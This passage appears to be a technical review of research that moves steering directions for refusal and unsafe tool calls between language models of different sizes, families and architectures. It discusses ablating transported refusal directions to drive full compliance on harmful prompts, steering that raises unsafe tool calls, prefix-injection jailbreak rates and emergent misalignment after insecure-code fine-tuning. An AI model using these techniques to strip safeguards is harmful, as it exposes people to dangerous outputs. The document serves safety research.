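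The direction differs from the usual refusal direction because every prompt behind it is harmful. The team sampled four answers to each prompt i, recorded the unsafe share zᵢ, and weighted the prompt's activation xᵢ by how far that share was from the average:

d = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) xᵢ

They did this in five languages, added the results and scaled the sum to length 1. To see what d measures, suppose that the model's answers to each prompt are either all unsafe or all safe, with a fraction p of the prompts in the unsafe group. The formula then becomes

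d = p(1 − p) × [mean(unsafe) − mean(safe)]

So d is essentially the difference in means between harmful requests the model acts on and those it doesn't. Adding it should produce more unsafe calls, and subtracting it fewer. Since both groups are harmful, the direction can't simply mark the presence of harm.

The team fitted a map for each of three pairs: Qwen3.5 9B to 27B, Ministral 3 8B to 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B to 70B. They used the version of ridge regression that first reduces activations to their principal components. They fitted the maps on 1,024 benign tool-use prompts and used another 512 to choose the number of components and the penalty, so they did not fit the maps to the class averages that can create an apparent transfer.

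The maps lost a lot of information. For all three pairs, the selected map used 256 components, the largest number available, so a larger map might have done better. Those components accounted for only 24% of the Qwen direction's squared length, 42% of Llama's and 59% of Ministral's. On fresh benign prompts, the normalised squared prediction error was 0.33 for Qwen, 0.25 for Ministral and 0.60 for Llama.

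The final tests used 40 scenarios in five languages, with four answers to each version, for a total of 800 answers per condition. The researchers added a direction to test whether it could induce unsafe calls when the system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. They subtracted it, without that instruction, to test whether it could reduce unsafe calls. The table gives the change in the unsafe rate in percentage points, and its last column compares the strengths of the two directions in the target.

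| Target and aim | Source with its own direction | Target, transported | Target, native | Transported strength relative to native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, raise | +76.51 | +76.01 | +0.88 | Double |
| Ministral 14B, raise | +6.27 | +3.62 | +7.38 | Equal |
| Llama 70B, raise | +19.67 | +27.50 | +76.82 | Half |
| Ministral 14B, reduce | −6.01 | −7.65 | −2.76 | Four times |
| Llama 70B, reduce | −26.51 | −35.15 | −29.92 | Equal |

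All five transported effects are distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple tests, though the interval for raising unsafe calls in Ministral runs from 0.45 to 9.55 points. Each transported effect is fairly close to the direction's effect in its source model. There is no test of reduction for Qwen because the 27B model made no eligible calls in the scenarios used to choose the strength.

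The transported directions had little effect on ordinary tasks, changing accuracy by between −2.19 and +0.11 points on 914 benign problems that required a tool call. This is partly because the researchers rejected any steering strength that lowered accuracy by more than five points on a smaller validation set. The benign problems were all in English, so the effect on accuracy in the other languages is unknown.

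The team also tested the source models' directions in simulated environments that executed the calls. In Qwen3.5-9B, adding the model's direction raised the share of tasks with an executed harmful action from 28.5% to 67.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the model's direction lowered the share from 59.5% to 41.8%. The team didn't repeat this test with transported directions in the larger models, so the evidence for transfer across scale covers only proposed calls.

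### Comparing directions at equal strength

The choice of strength affects the comparison between transported and native directions. For each direction, the researchers tried several strengths on 17 harmful scenarios in the target model and kept the smallest that came close to the best result. They therefore often applied the two directions at different strengths, as the table above shows. The complete method also requires testing the target model on harmful prompts, although the map needs only benign ones.

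To separate the effect of direction from that of strength, Bonás and colleagues ran several control directions at the strength chosen for the transported one. As defined, the controls come from the target model's own activations. The "any tool call" direction uses the same harmful requests but replaces the unsafe labels with labels for whether the model called any tool. The permuted direction shuffles the unsafe labels between groups of related scenarios. Changes are again in percentage points.

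| Direction | Qwen 27B, raise | Ministral 14B, raise | Llama 70B, raise | Ministral 14B, reduce | Llama 70B, reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transported | +76.01 | +3.62 | +27.50 | −7.65 | −35.15 |
| Native | Not tested | +7.38 | +45.75 | −10.54 | −29.92 |
| Any tool call | +19.00 | +8.00 | +41.38 | −10.29 | −28.41 |
| Permuted labels | 0.00 | −0.12 | +46.50 | +6.78 | −17.55 |
| Probe | 0.00 | +1.00 | +5.75 | −3.14 | −14.77 |
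| Three random directions | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.12 | −0.50 to +0.25 | −0.50 to +1.63 | −1.01 to +0.76 |

Much of the inconsistency between native and transported directions disappears when they are applied at equal strength. In Ministral, the transported direction had four times the native direction's strength when it appeared much better at reducing unsafe calls. At equal strength, the native direction reduces them more, although the interval for the difference reaches zero. The native direction is also better at raising unsafe calls in both Ministral and Llama. The transported direction does better only at reducing unsafe calls in Llama, by 5.13 points, with an interval from 0.08 to 12.40.

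Random directions have almost no effect in these target models, so the size of the added vector alone doesn't explain the result. They had more effect in one source model, Llama-3.1-8B, where adding them lowered the unsafe rate by 10 to 15 points.

The permuted direction gives the result that is hardest to reconcile with transfer into Llama. It contains no valid information about which requests led to unsafe calls, yet it raised unsafe calls by 46.50 points, compared with 27.50 for the transported direction. One explanation is chance, since the team used a single shuffle and the shuffled labels may happen to resemble the real ones. Each direction comes from only 35 scenarios, and the activations vary mostly along a few axes, so two groupings of the prompts can give similar mean differences, as they did in Sadeghi and Becker's shuffles.

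Another possibility is that many contrasts between harmful requests affect tool calls in this model. The layer the team selected is very close to the output of the 70B model, where a direction can affect the choice of the next token with little further processing. A vector that makes the tokens that begin a tool call more likely would increase unsafe calls without representing safety. Either way, the 27.50-point increase is weak evidence that information specific to unsafe behaviour transferred.

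The existing controls test whether the transported direction has a stronger effect than other directions in the target model. They don't test whether the map would make any contrast between the small model's harmful prompts effective. Testing this requires a control that is missing, in which a shuffled direction from the small model is sent through the same map.

The Qwen results are stronger evidence that the effect is specific to the transported direction. In the 27B model, the transported direction produced unsafe calls in 76% of answers, while the permuted, probe and random directions produced essentially none at the same strength. The transported direction lowered accuracy on benign tool use by 2.2 points, compared with 3.8 to 7.3 for the random directions and 25.4 for the permuted direction.

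### Unsafe calls or tool calls in general

In the three source models, the direction for unsafe calls is almost identical to the direction for any tool call, with cosines between 0.995 and 0.9997. It might therefore control tool use in general and have no particular connection with safety.

The results on benign tasks are evidence against that explanation, because a general switch should have reduced legitimate calls as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the native direction lowered the unsafe rate by 26.5 points, but the model still made a call on 903 of the 914 benign problems, compared with 911 before. In Llama-3.1-70B, subtracting the transported direction left benign accuracy unchanged.

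The two directions may coincide because both are derived only from harmful requests. When a model calls a tool in response to such a request, it is usually complying, so tool calls and compliance nearly always occur together. The direction could then represent a choice between acting and declining that matters mainly when a request is questionable. Separating that choice from tool use more firmly would require adding benign requests where a model can reasonably either call a tool or answer in text.

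### How much depends on the judge

The unsafe rates are based on the judgments of one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with no human labels to check them against. For Llama-3.1-70B, Bonás and colleagues had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5, judge all 952 answers that contained a potentially harmful call. The two disagreed on 59% of these answers.

| Judge | Unsafe before subtracting | Unsafe after | Change in points | Relative reduction |
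|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 53.6% | 15.0% | −38.62 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.15 | 73% |
| Grok | 18.3% | 5.9% | −12.38 | 68% |

In percentage points, the reduction is three times as large with Claude as the judge as it is with Grok. In relative terms, steering removed roughly 70% of the unsafe calls under all three judges, which differ mainly in their threshold for harm. The increases follow the same pattern. They range from 11.38 points with Grok to 30.00 with Claude, but under each judge there were between five and eight times as many unsafe calls as before. The transported direction therefore works in Llama-70B under all three judges, but a figure such as "35 points safer" depends on the judge.

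The number of answers also makes the results look more precise than they are, because the 800 answers in each condition come from 40 scenarios in 19 families of related requests. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated intervals, but the intervals treat the chosen layers, strengths and labels as fixed. The researchers had seen earlier results on these test scenarios, so the final figures aren't an independent replication.

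### Why neither kind of direction wins consistently

The number of unsafe answers from the target model probably explains part of the remaining difference between native and transported directions. A native direction depends on these answers, and a model that rarely gives them provides few examples. Qwen3.5-27B made unsafe calls in only 1% of its test answers, even without the instruction to refuse. In the scenarios used to choose its layer, it gave four unsafe answers, all in one family of scenarios. A direction computed from so few examples would mostly reflect the topics of those requests.

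The smaller Qwen model misbehaves somewhat more often and gives a better estimate. There is indirect evidence for this in the any-tool-call direction computed in the 27B model, which raised unsafe calls by only 19 points at the strength where the transported direction raised them by 76. The equivalent direction in the 9B model raised them by 72.5 points. Double strength therefore probably does not explain all of the transported direction's advantage in Qwen, though nobody has tested the native direction at that strength.

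Llama's 70B model, by contrast, made unsafe calls in 48% of its answers when it wasn't instructed to refuse, so it had plenty of examples for computing a native direction. Transport then adds the map's errors but little information that the native direction lacked. This would explain why the native direction was better at raising unsafe calls, but not why the transported direction was slightly better at reducing them.

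For the same reason, Bonás and colleagues also compressed each source model to 4-bit precision and used the compressed copy's answers to label the original model's activations. Qwen's compressed copy made unsafe calls 8% of the time, compared with 4% for the original. When the researchers kept only eight randomly chosen scenario families, the original's labels were too uniform to define a direction in 12.2% of draws, compared with 1.1% for the copy's labels. With all the data, the two sets of labels gave directions with cosine similarities of about 0.98 and nearly equal effects. A less reliable version of a model, whether compressed or smaller, can therefore supply useful examples of failure.

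The effect of steering depends on how strongly a model responds as well as on how well the directions match. Within each source model, Bonás and colleagues computed directions from one language and applied them in another. Ministral's directions were the most alike, with an average cosine of 0.90, but changed the unsafe rate by only about 5 or 6 points, because the limits on side effects allowed only weak steering. In Qwen, the Spanish direction raised unsafe calls on Portuguese prompts by 87 points, while the Portuguese direction raised them on Spanish prompts by 62. Since the cosine between the two directions is the same either way, the difference must come from how the model responds to each kind of prompt. The small effects of transport into Ministral-14B may likewise be due more to Ministral than to the map.

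These results support a limited form of shared representation between smaller and larger models. A linear map learned from ordinary tool use can convert the difference between acting on a harmful request and declining it into a direction that changes the behaviour of a model almost nine times larger. The Qwen pair gives the best evidence that the converted direction is specific, and the Llama pair shows that transfer can work between separately trained models of very different sizes. No pair yet combines a large size difference with controls that rule out a less specific effect.

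## Transfer between model families

Models from different families have different developers, training data and, usually, tokenizers. A direction that works across families is therefore better evidence of a common representation than one that works between two sizes of the same model, provided the map between the models didn't create the direction.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) fitted linear maps between the chat models Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Four of the six ordered pairs combine models from different families, and the other two combine Llama generations that Meta trained separately.

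The team transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts. Seven came from sets of two-choice questions: AI coordination, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy, and refusal (declining to give opinions). The other four were harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. The team fitted the map by ordinary least squares, with no offset or penalty. In the main tests, they fitted it on the same contrasting texts that define the concept. They then repeated the tests with a map fitted on the texts of a different concept.

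The table shows what happened when they added the harmfulness vector. Each number is the percentage of answers that a classifier rated harmful.

| Source and target | No steering | Native vector | Map from harmfulness texts | Map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama3.1 to Llama2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Llama2 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama3.1 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
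| Llama2 to Llama3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen2 to Llama3.1 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |

### One concept's map used for another

The fourth column looks like near-perfect transfer, but a map fitted on the defining texts is open to the class-average problem. Qwen2-7B has 3,584 coordinates and the two Llama models have 4,096. With fewer texts than that, an exact fit would simply return the native direction. (For harmfulness and the other three concepts in its group, the vector is the first principal component of the paired differences instead of their mean. An exact fit turns it into a weighted sum of the target's own differences, which should be nearly as good.)

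The results for the seven two-choice sets fit this explanation. The probability of the intended answer was within one percentage point of the native vector's result in 37 of 42 cases with a map from the concept's own texts, but in only nine with a map from another concept.

The same problem affects what Huang and colleagues call weak-to-strong transfer. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made at most 54% of that model's own answers harmful, but after conversion it made almost 90% of Qwen2-7B's answers harmful. The 7B model's native vector reaches 88%, and a map fitted on harmfulness texts would return something close to that native vector no matter how poor the small model's vector was.

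A map fitted on one concept can transfer another concept's vector, but with a substantial loss of effect. The last column of the table tests this directly. With maps fitted on another concept, the transferred vectors raised harmful answers to 51% on average, about half the effect of the native vectors. The average was 58% for the four cross-family pairs and 37% for the two Llama pairs. Across all eleven concepts, these maps moved the target in the intended direction in 86 of 108 comparisons, compared with 96 of 108 for maps fitted on the concept's own texts. (Huang and colleagues report 17 and 4 failures "in 216 cases", but each of their tables has only 108 transfers.)

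They take the generality of the maps as a sign of a universal structure, and note that matrices fitted on different concepts are numerically similar. Part of that similarity may come from the missing offset. Without one, each matrix has to convert the source's average activation into the target's average, and this conversion, common to all the matrices, could account for much of each one. The seven question sets also have the same format.

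The controls were incomplete. Copying vectors between the two Llama models without a map mostly moved the two answer probabilities towards 50%, as did sending vectors through a random matrix, so the fitted map matters. But the distances reported between fitted and random matrices imply that the random entries had a variance of about 1, which would make a vector roughly 60 times longer. Unless the researchers rescaled the result, the random-matrix control mainly tested the effect of adding a much longer vector. They ran neither control for harmfulness, so it is unclear how much of the 51% an arbitrary vector of the same length would have produced.

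### Refusal as a mixture of concepts

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) transfers the refusal direction without fitting a map on individual prompts. It expresses the source model's refusal direction as a weighted mixture of 20 concept directions, then mixes the target model's directions for the same concepts, using the same weights. The concepts include mathematics, coding, sentiment, negation, legal language and privacy. Each concept direction is a difference in means between 50 texts that express the concept and 50 similar texts that don't.

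Let the columns of A_S be the source's 20 concept directions and the columns of A_T the target's. The hypothesis is that a single list of 20 weights, w, describes refusal in both models:

r_S ≈ A_S w

r_T ≈ A_T w

The weights come from a ridge regression in the source, with penalty μ:

w = (A_SᵀA_S + μI)⁻¹A_Sᵀr_S

Combining the target's concept directions using the weights in w then gives the transported direction A_T w. If the hypothesis is right, nobody has to compute a refusal direction in the target.

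The method is closer to an ordinary map than it appears. Substituting w into the second equation gives

A_T w = A_T(A_SᵀA_S + μI)⁻¹A_Sᵀr_S

The matrix that multiplies r_S equals the ridge map fitted with the 20 pairs of concept directions as anchors. It can transfer only the part of r_S in the span of the source model's concept directions, and its output always lies in the span of the target model's.

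Concept directions also determine which layers to pair. At each layer, Cristofano centres the 20 directions, scales them to length 1 and records the cosine between every two of them. This gives a 20 × 20 table that doesn't depend on the model's width or axes. The similarity between two layers is the cosine between their tables. Dynamic time warping, a method for lining up two sequences that progress at different speeds, then finds the best pairing that keeps the layers in order. Cristofano includes only source layers where a probe identifies refusal with more than 90% accuracy.

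The experiments ablated the rebuilt direction in eight model pairs. A language model classified each of the answers to 300 harmful prompts as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

| Source and target | Refusal before | Refusal after | Full compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B to Ministral-3-14B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B to Ministral-3-3B | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
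| Ministral-3-3B to Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Ministral-3-14B to Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B to Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Ministral-3-3B to Ministral-3-14B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B to "GPT-OSS-20B" | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B to GLM-4.6V | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed, and the largest drop was 1.2 points. For the second pair in the table, the transfer lowered refusal by 81.0 percentage points. A random direction lowered it by 2.1 points and a shuffled layer pairing by 5.6, while a direction rebuilt from a mathematics recipe raised it by 1.2. In the three other pairs that Cristofano tested, random directions lowered refusal by only 0.8 to 3.2 points.

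If this result is correct as reported, it is the strongest transfer of refusal between model families so far, and it supposedly used no information about refusal in the target model.

### Refusal data among the concepts

Cristofano allows only "benign/concept prompts" on the target model and excludes harmful prompts and refusal labels, but the list of concepts contradicts this. Concept 2, "Deception/Malicious", contrasts harmful requests with harmless fact-checking. The examples include requests for phishing emails and fraud scripts, and the appendix describes the harmful texts as standard red-teaming prompts. Concept 14 contrasts answers that comply with answers that refuse, and Concept 19 contrasts stock refusals with blunt demands.

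The target's direction for concept 2 is therefore a refusal direction computed from the target itself. Fifty prompts of each kind are more than enough to compute one, since Armstrong and colleagues needed only 16. A recipe that puts all its weight on concept 2, out of the 20 concepts, would suppress refusal in the target whether or not the two models share anything else.

Cristofano reports that refusal correlates most strongly with deception, safety warnings and legal language, and that the profile of correlations in Qwen3-VL-2B matches the one in Ministral-3-14B at 0.865. Much of this match follows from the choice of concepts, because in any two models a refusal direction computed from harmful prompts should correlate strongly with a concept computed from other harmful prompts and weakly with mathematics.

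The controls can't rule out that the transferred direction is mostly the target's own harm direction, because such a direction would give the same results in all of them. A better test would repeat the transfer without concepts 2, 14 and 19, and probably without the one for safety warnings. Shuffling the weights among the remaining concepts would show whether the recipe matters. Adding a native direction for each target to the table would show how much worse a foreign recipe performs.

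### What the cleaning step leaves

The method has an internal difficulty as well. Before computing the recipe, Cristofano cleans the source's refusal direction by subtracting the part that a ridge regression attributes to the concepts. Write A for A_S and r for the original direction:

β = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀr

r_clean = r − Aβ

Cristofano then describes r_clean as a mixture of concepts, apparently the same ones. To find what is left for the recipe to describe, multiply the second line by Aᵀ:

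Aᵀr_clean = Aᵀr − AᵀAβ

The definition of β says that Aᵀr = AᵀAβ + λβ. Substituting this in leaves

Aᵀr_clean = λβ

The recipe depends on r_clean only through this product, so

w = λ(AᵀA + μI)⁻¹β

With λ = 0, the cleaning removes everything the concepts can describe, so the recipe is a list of 20 zeros. The recipe for a positive λ comes entirely from what the penalty kept the regression from removing.

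To see how this remainder compares with the recipe for the original direction, split the recipe along the principal axes of AᵀA. Each axis is a combination of concepts. Its eigenvalue s is large where the concept directions reinforce one another and small where they nearly cancel. Along each axis, cleaning multiplies the recipe by

λ/(s + λ)

If all 20 concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles, every s is 1 and cleaning shrinks all the weights by the same factor. This has no effect on the transfer, because ablation uses only the direction of the rebuilt vector. If the concepts overlap, cleaning distorts the recipe. For example, with λ = 0.1 and two concepts whose directions have a cosine of 0.6, cleaning turns a recipe of (1, 0) into one proportional to (1, −0.55). In a target whose concepts have the same angle, the vector rebuilt from the cleaned recipe has a cosine of 0.84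 with the original. With a small penalty, cleaning gives the most weight to combinations in which the concepts nearly cancel, which are also the ones that noise affects most.

Therefore, only a shrunken and possibly distorted copy of the uncleaned recipe can transfer. The part of the refusal direction outside the 20 concepts survives the cleaning in the source model, but the recipe cannot represent it.

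This derivation assumes that the cleaning uses all 20 concepts. Centring and rescaling the concept directions before the second regression doesn't fix the method, because the recipe still depends only on λβ. Cristofano's earlier paper, *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026), describes a cleaning that subtracts only the groups of concepts labelled "Shield" and "Confound". If the transfer study did the same, the other concepts keep their full weight. However, someone cleaning a refusal direction would naturally leave in the concepts for harm and refusal, which would make the recipe depend even more on the target's harmful prompts.

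Some details of the experiment are also hard to check. Cristofano says that "GPT-OSS-20B" refers to an "anonymized internal research model", yet cites the model card for OpenAI's publicly available gpt-oss-20b, so it is unclear which model that row describes. The 300 harmful prompts come from JailbreakBench, whose standard set has only 100 harmful requests. The refusal rates may still be right, and the study may well have found directions that control refusal in its targets, but it doesn't show that those directions came from the source models.

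### How much the family matters

The best estimate of cross-family transfer comes from the maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on ordinary questions alone. Transferred refusal directions recovered 53% of the native direction's effect in the 82 model pairs that cross families, compared with 58% in the 18 pairs within a family. The 95% intervals are wide (35–67% and 30–88%), so related models may still have a moderate advantage. Any such advantage is smaller than the differences between individual target models, where recovery ranged from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B.

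The high figure of 81% for Gemma-2-2B suggests that poor alignment was not the main reason the same model resisted steering in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. However, the 81% is for adding refusal, not suppressing it.

They also ablated the transported directions. The maps from ordinary questions recovered 71% of the native effect, with an interval of 53–92%. It is odd that ablation did better than addition, because the arithmetic in the first section implies that an imperfect match should weaken ablation more. The difference probably comes from the strength used for addition, which was the smallest tested strength at which the native direction made the target refuse half of the harmless prompts. A less well aligned direction may not reach that refusal rate at the same strength. When they compared the directions across all strengths, recovery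 by addition rose from 54% to 67%.

The choice of source model affects recovery more than whether the source belongs to the target's family. Average recovery ranged from 28% for directions from Qwen2.5-1.5B to 69% for those from Llama-3.1-70B. Armstrong and colleagues could partly predict the better sources without any refusal data. They replaced the target's activation on an ordinary question with the map's prediction and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. Picking the source with the smallest change for each target raised average recovery to 67%, while the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

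The transfers by Sadeghi and Becker are independent evidence that unrelated model families share concept directions, but they cover only truthfulness and sentiment. The evidence for refusal still comes mainly from one study.

### Correspondence at the output

Transfer between families does not necessarily mean that the models process requests in the same way. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between the final activations of separately trained models and passed the converted activations through the target model's output layer. For some pairs, this produced coherent text. On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% and Llama3-8B scored 58%. Qwen's activations passed through Llama's output layer scored 68%, while Llama's activations passed through Qwen's output layer scored 48%. Answer quality thus depended on the source model, which had done nearly all the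 computation.

Across 34 model pairs, text quality had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text into the same tokens. Every source model below 4 billion parameters gave poor results. The correspondence between models appeared only in the last one or two layers. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share an output space, which is not evidence that they reason in the same way.

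Their result is a reason for caution about transfers at late layers, where a vector may work mainly by making particular words more likely. It conflicts less than it seems to with the refusal transfers of Armstrong and colleagues, most of which were at middle layers. A map used to generate text has to convert almost everything relevant to the next word, at every token, while a map used for steering only has to roughly preserve one direction. At the middle layer, Armstrong and colleagues' maps explained only 47% of the variance in the target model's activations on new questions, which would be poor for generating text but was enough to transfer about half of the refusal effect.

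In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose more broadly that a model's capabilities correspond to directions in a low-dimensional space, and that a linear map can carry these directions to other models. To get a direction, they subtract the activations of a version of the model without the capability, such as a base model, from those of a version with it, such as the post-trained model. They fit the map on activations from the source and target versions that lack the capability, so the fitting data contains no contrast between having the capability and lacking it.

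The paper's main results are for reasoning within the Qwen family. A direction for step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5-14B raised Qwen1.5-7B's score on the MATH benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1%. A mathematics direction from Qwen3-4B-Base raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on another test from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of the post-trained 14B model. The paper also mentions consistent gains in preliminary tests between families. But according to its analysis, the method amplifies abilities that the target model already has. If refusal behaves similarly, transfer should work best in models that can already refuse, and the results are little evidence of whether two families treat the same requests as harmful.

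### A transfer that random directions matched

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tested a related safety direction across four model families, but comparison with the controls undermines its apparently successful result. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The misalignment direction is each model's mean final-layer activation after fine-tuning minus its mean before.

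Misbehaviour was scored as the number of answers, out of 115, that contained code or insecure programming patterns, although most of the prompts had nothing to do with code. Subtracting a model's native direction lowered this count by 21 to 51. Random directions of the same length lowered it by at most two in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and gave mixed results in Gemma.

Syed then used a ridge map to transfer each direction to the other three models. The table shows the change in the number of such answers, out of 115.

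| Source | Qwen as target | Gemma as target | Llama as target | Ministral as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | – | 0 | −46 | −25 |
| Gemma | −43 | – | −23 | −20 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Ministral | −1 | 0 | −13 | – |

Six of the twelve transfers clearly reduced the misbehaviour, and the largest reduction nearly matched that of the native directions. But in all six, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction. Syed concludes that the transferred directions suppress the misbehaviour by disturbing the target model, and that linear maps can't provide targeted correction across families.

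The conclusion about disturbance is sound, but the one about linear maps is too general. In Llama, random directions had almost no effect at the size of the native direction but a large effect at the size of the transported one. Since the model and layer were the same, the transported vectors must have changed the activations much more. The method used the map's raw output without the rescaling that Poppi and colleagues apply, so nothing kept the vectors at a suitable length for the target model. Length might also explain the failures. Five of the six ineffective transfers changed the count by exactly zero, as one would expect if the vectors were too short to alter any answer. Syed attributes the pattern in the table to "donor" and "receiver" families, but differences in vector length could partly explain it.

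The anchors were another likely weakness. The maps were fitted on only 115 evaluation prompts, so they were unlikely to capture the change that fine-tuning produced. Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fitted on one domain of questions, such as mathematics or law, explained 48% of the variance on new questions from that domain but predicted worse than a constant guess on other domains. Syed's four models also all have fewer than 4 billion parameters, and Gorbett and Jana got poor results at the same final layer with models below that size.

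According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal (2026) transferred concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models and counted how often steering had the intended effect. The win rate was 71.0% with transferred directions, 68.0% with native ones and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the transferred directions was not statistically significant. The positive control also failed, because native directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points. There was almost no effect to transfer, so these averages can't show whether the models share the concepts.

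## Transfer from transformers to other architectures

Nearly all the language models discussed so far are transformers, which use attention to weigh earlier tokens and copy information from the most relevant ones. If refusal directions depended on attention, safety tools built on them would fail in models that work differently. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this by transporting refusal directions from two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, into models that use little or no attention.

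Transfer from transformers to other architectures also requires a map between the models' activation spaces. Falcon-Mamba and Llama have the same width, but Llama's unconverted refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with Falcon-Mamba's own, which is typical of random vectors. This is consistent with the null result that Shnaidman and colleagues got when they copied a vector without converting it.

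### Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2

Attention becomes expensive for long texts because every token looks back at all the earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a state-space model, which instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token. With xₜ for a layer's input at token t and sₜ for the state, the update and the output are

sₜ = exp(ΔₜA) sₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dxₜ

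A and D stay fixed after training, while the model computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from each token. The step size Δₜ controls how much of the old state fades and how much the new token adds. Each layer also has a convolution that mixes in preceding tokens, as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes.

RWKV-6 is a recurrent network, which also carries a fixed-size state from token to token. Each layer has a time mix, which combines the current token with the past, and a channel mix, which mainly reworks the current token's features.

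In *The Zamba2 Suite*, Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues (2024) describe Zamba2-7B, a hybrid they built mostly from Mamba2 layers, with two attention blocks that the model reuses in alternation. Attention appears in only 13 of its 81 layers. They explain that pure state-space models seem weaker at learning from examples in the prompt and at finding details in long texts, and that some attention makes up for this with little loss of efficiency.

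### The write site

Bosco and Srinivasan define the "write site" as the point just before a layer's output joins the residual stream. They use the output of the attention block in a transformer, the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba, and the time mix in RWKV-6. Zamba2 has two kinds of write site, one for its Mamba layers and one for attention.

A refusal direction computed at a write site differs from one computed in the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a running sum, its difference in means at layer ℓ is also a sum:

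r_residual = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_ℓ

Here r₀ is the difference between the initial token vectors of harmful and harmless prompts, and each later term is the difference at one write site. A direction extracted from the residual stream therefore includes differences in wording and topic from early layers, which may be largely unrelated to refusal.

To test whether the site matters for estimating the refusal direction or for applying it, the researchers steered two models towards refusal in three ways, using a vector of the same length each time. They used 100 harmful prompts with prefix injection, a jailbreak that dictates how the answer begins. Without steering, the attack succeeded 98% of the time in both models.

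| Direction estimated at | Applied at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

With the write-site direction, the steering location made little difference. With the residual-stream direction, the defence failed completely in Falcon-Mamba. The 100% unsafe rate doesn't mean that the model complied every time, because its text broke down and the judge counted garbled answers as unsafe.

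The exact tie in Falcon-Mamba is a matter of arithmetic, as Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge. A Mamba layer does nothing with its output y except add it to the residual stream h, so for a push αu,

h + (y + αu) = (h + y) + αu

The two interventions are the same operation except in Mistral, where they differ slightly because the second half of the layer uses the attention output before the layer ends. Mistral is therefore the only model in the table that really tests whether location matters, and its two sites sometimes gave different results at other strengths.

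Results on RWKV-6 conflict with the claim that location is irrelevant. Pushing along the refusal direction at the time-mix output cut attack success from 47.5% to 17.5%. Applying the time-mix direction to the residual stream never changed the rate by more than 2.5 points, even though the largest push was about 19 times as long. The model also stayed coherent after a push along the residual stream's own direction that was four times the length of a typical activation. A push that large would normally make a model's output incoherent, so the residual-stream intervention may not have reached the later layers properly.

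Whether directions estimated in the residual stream fail also depends on how strongly they are applied. In a test of weaker steering on 40 prompts, Llama's residual-stream direction lowered attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and left every answer coherent. The write-site direction could not lower it below 20% without making some answers incoherent. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that write-site directions usually tolerate a wider range of strengths.

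The effect of steering directions doesn't come from mixing information between tokens. Directions from the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes tokens one at a time, worked about as well as those from attention in Llama, and much better in Mistral. In Falcon-Mamba, steering only the term Dxₜ, which carries nothing from the state, lowered attack success from 100% to 17.5% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 13% to 43%.

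### Suppressing refusal through a ridge map

To transfer directions, Bosco and Srinivasan fitted ridge maps between transformers and two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba. They then suppressed the transported direction while the target model answered harmful prompts. They call this removing the direction, but its strength is adjustable, so unlike ordinary ablation it can push activations past zero. The table gives attack success rates in percent, which should rise if the transported direction controls refusal.

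| Source and target | No steering | Native | Transported | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
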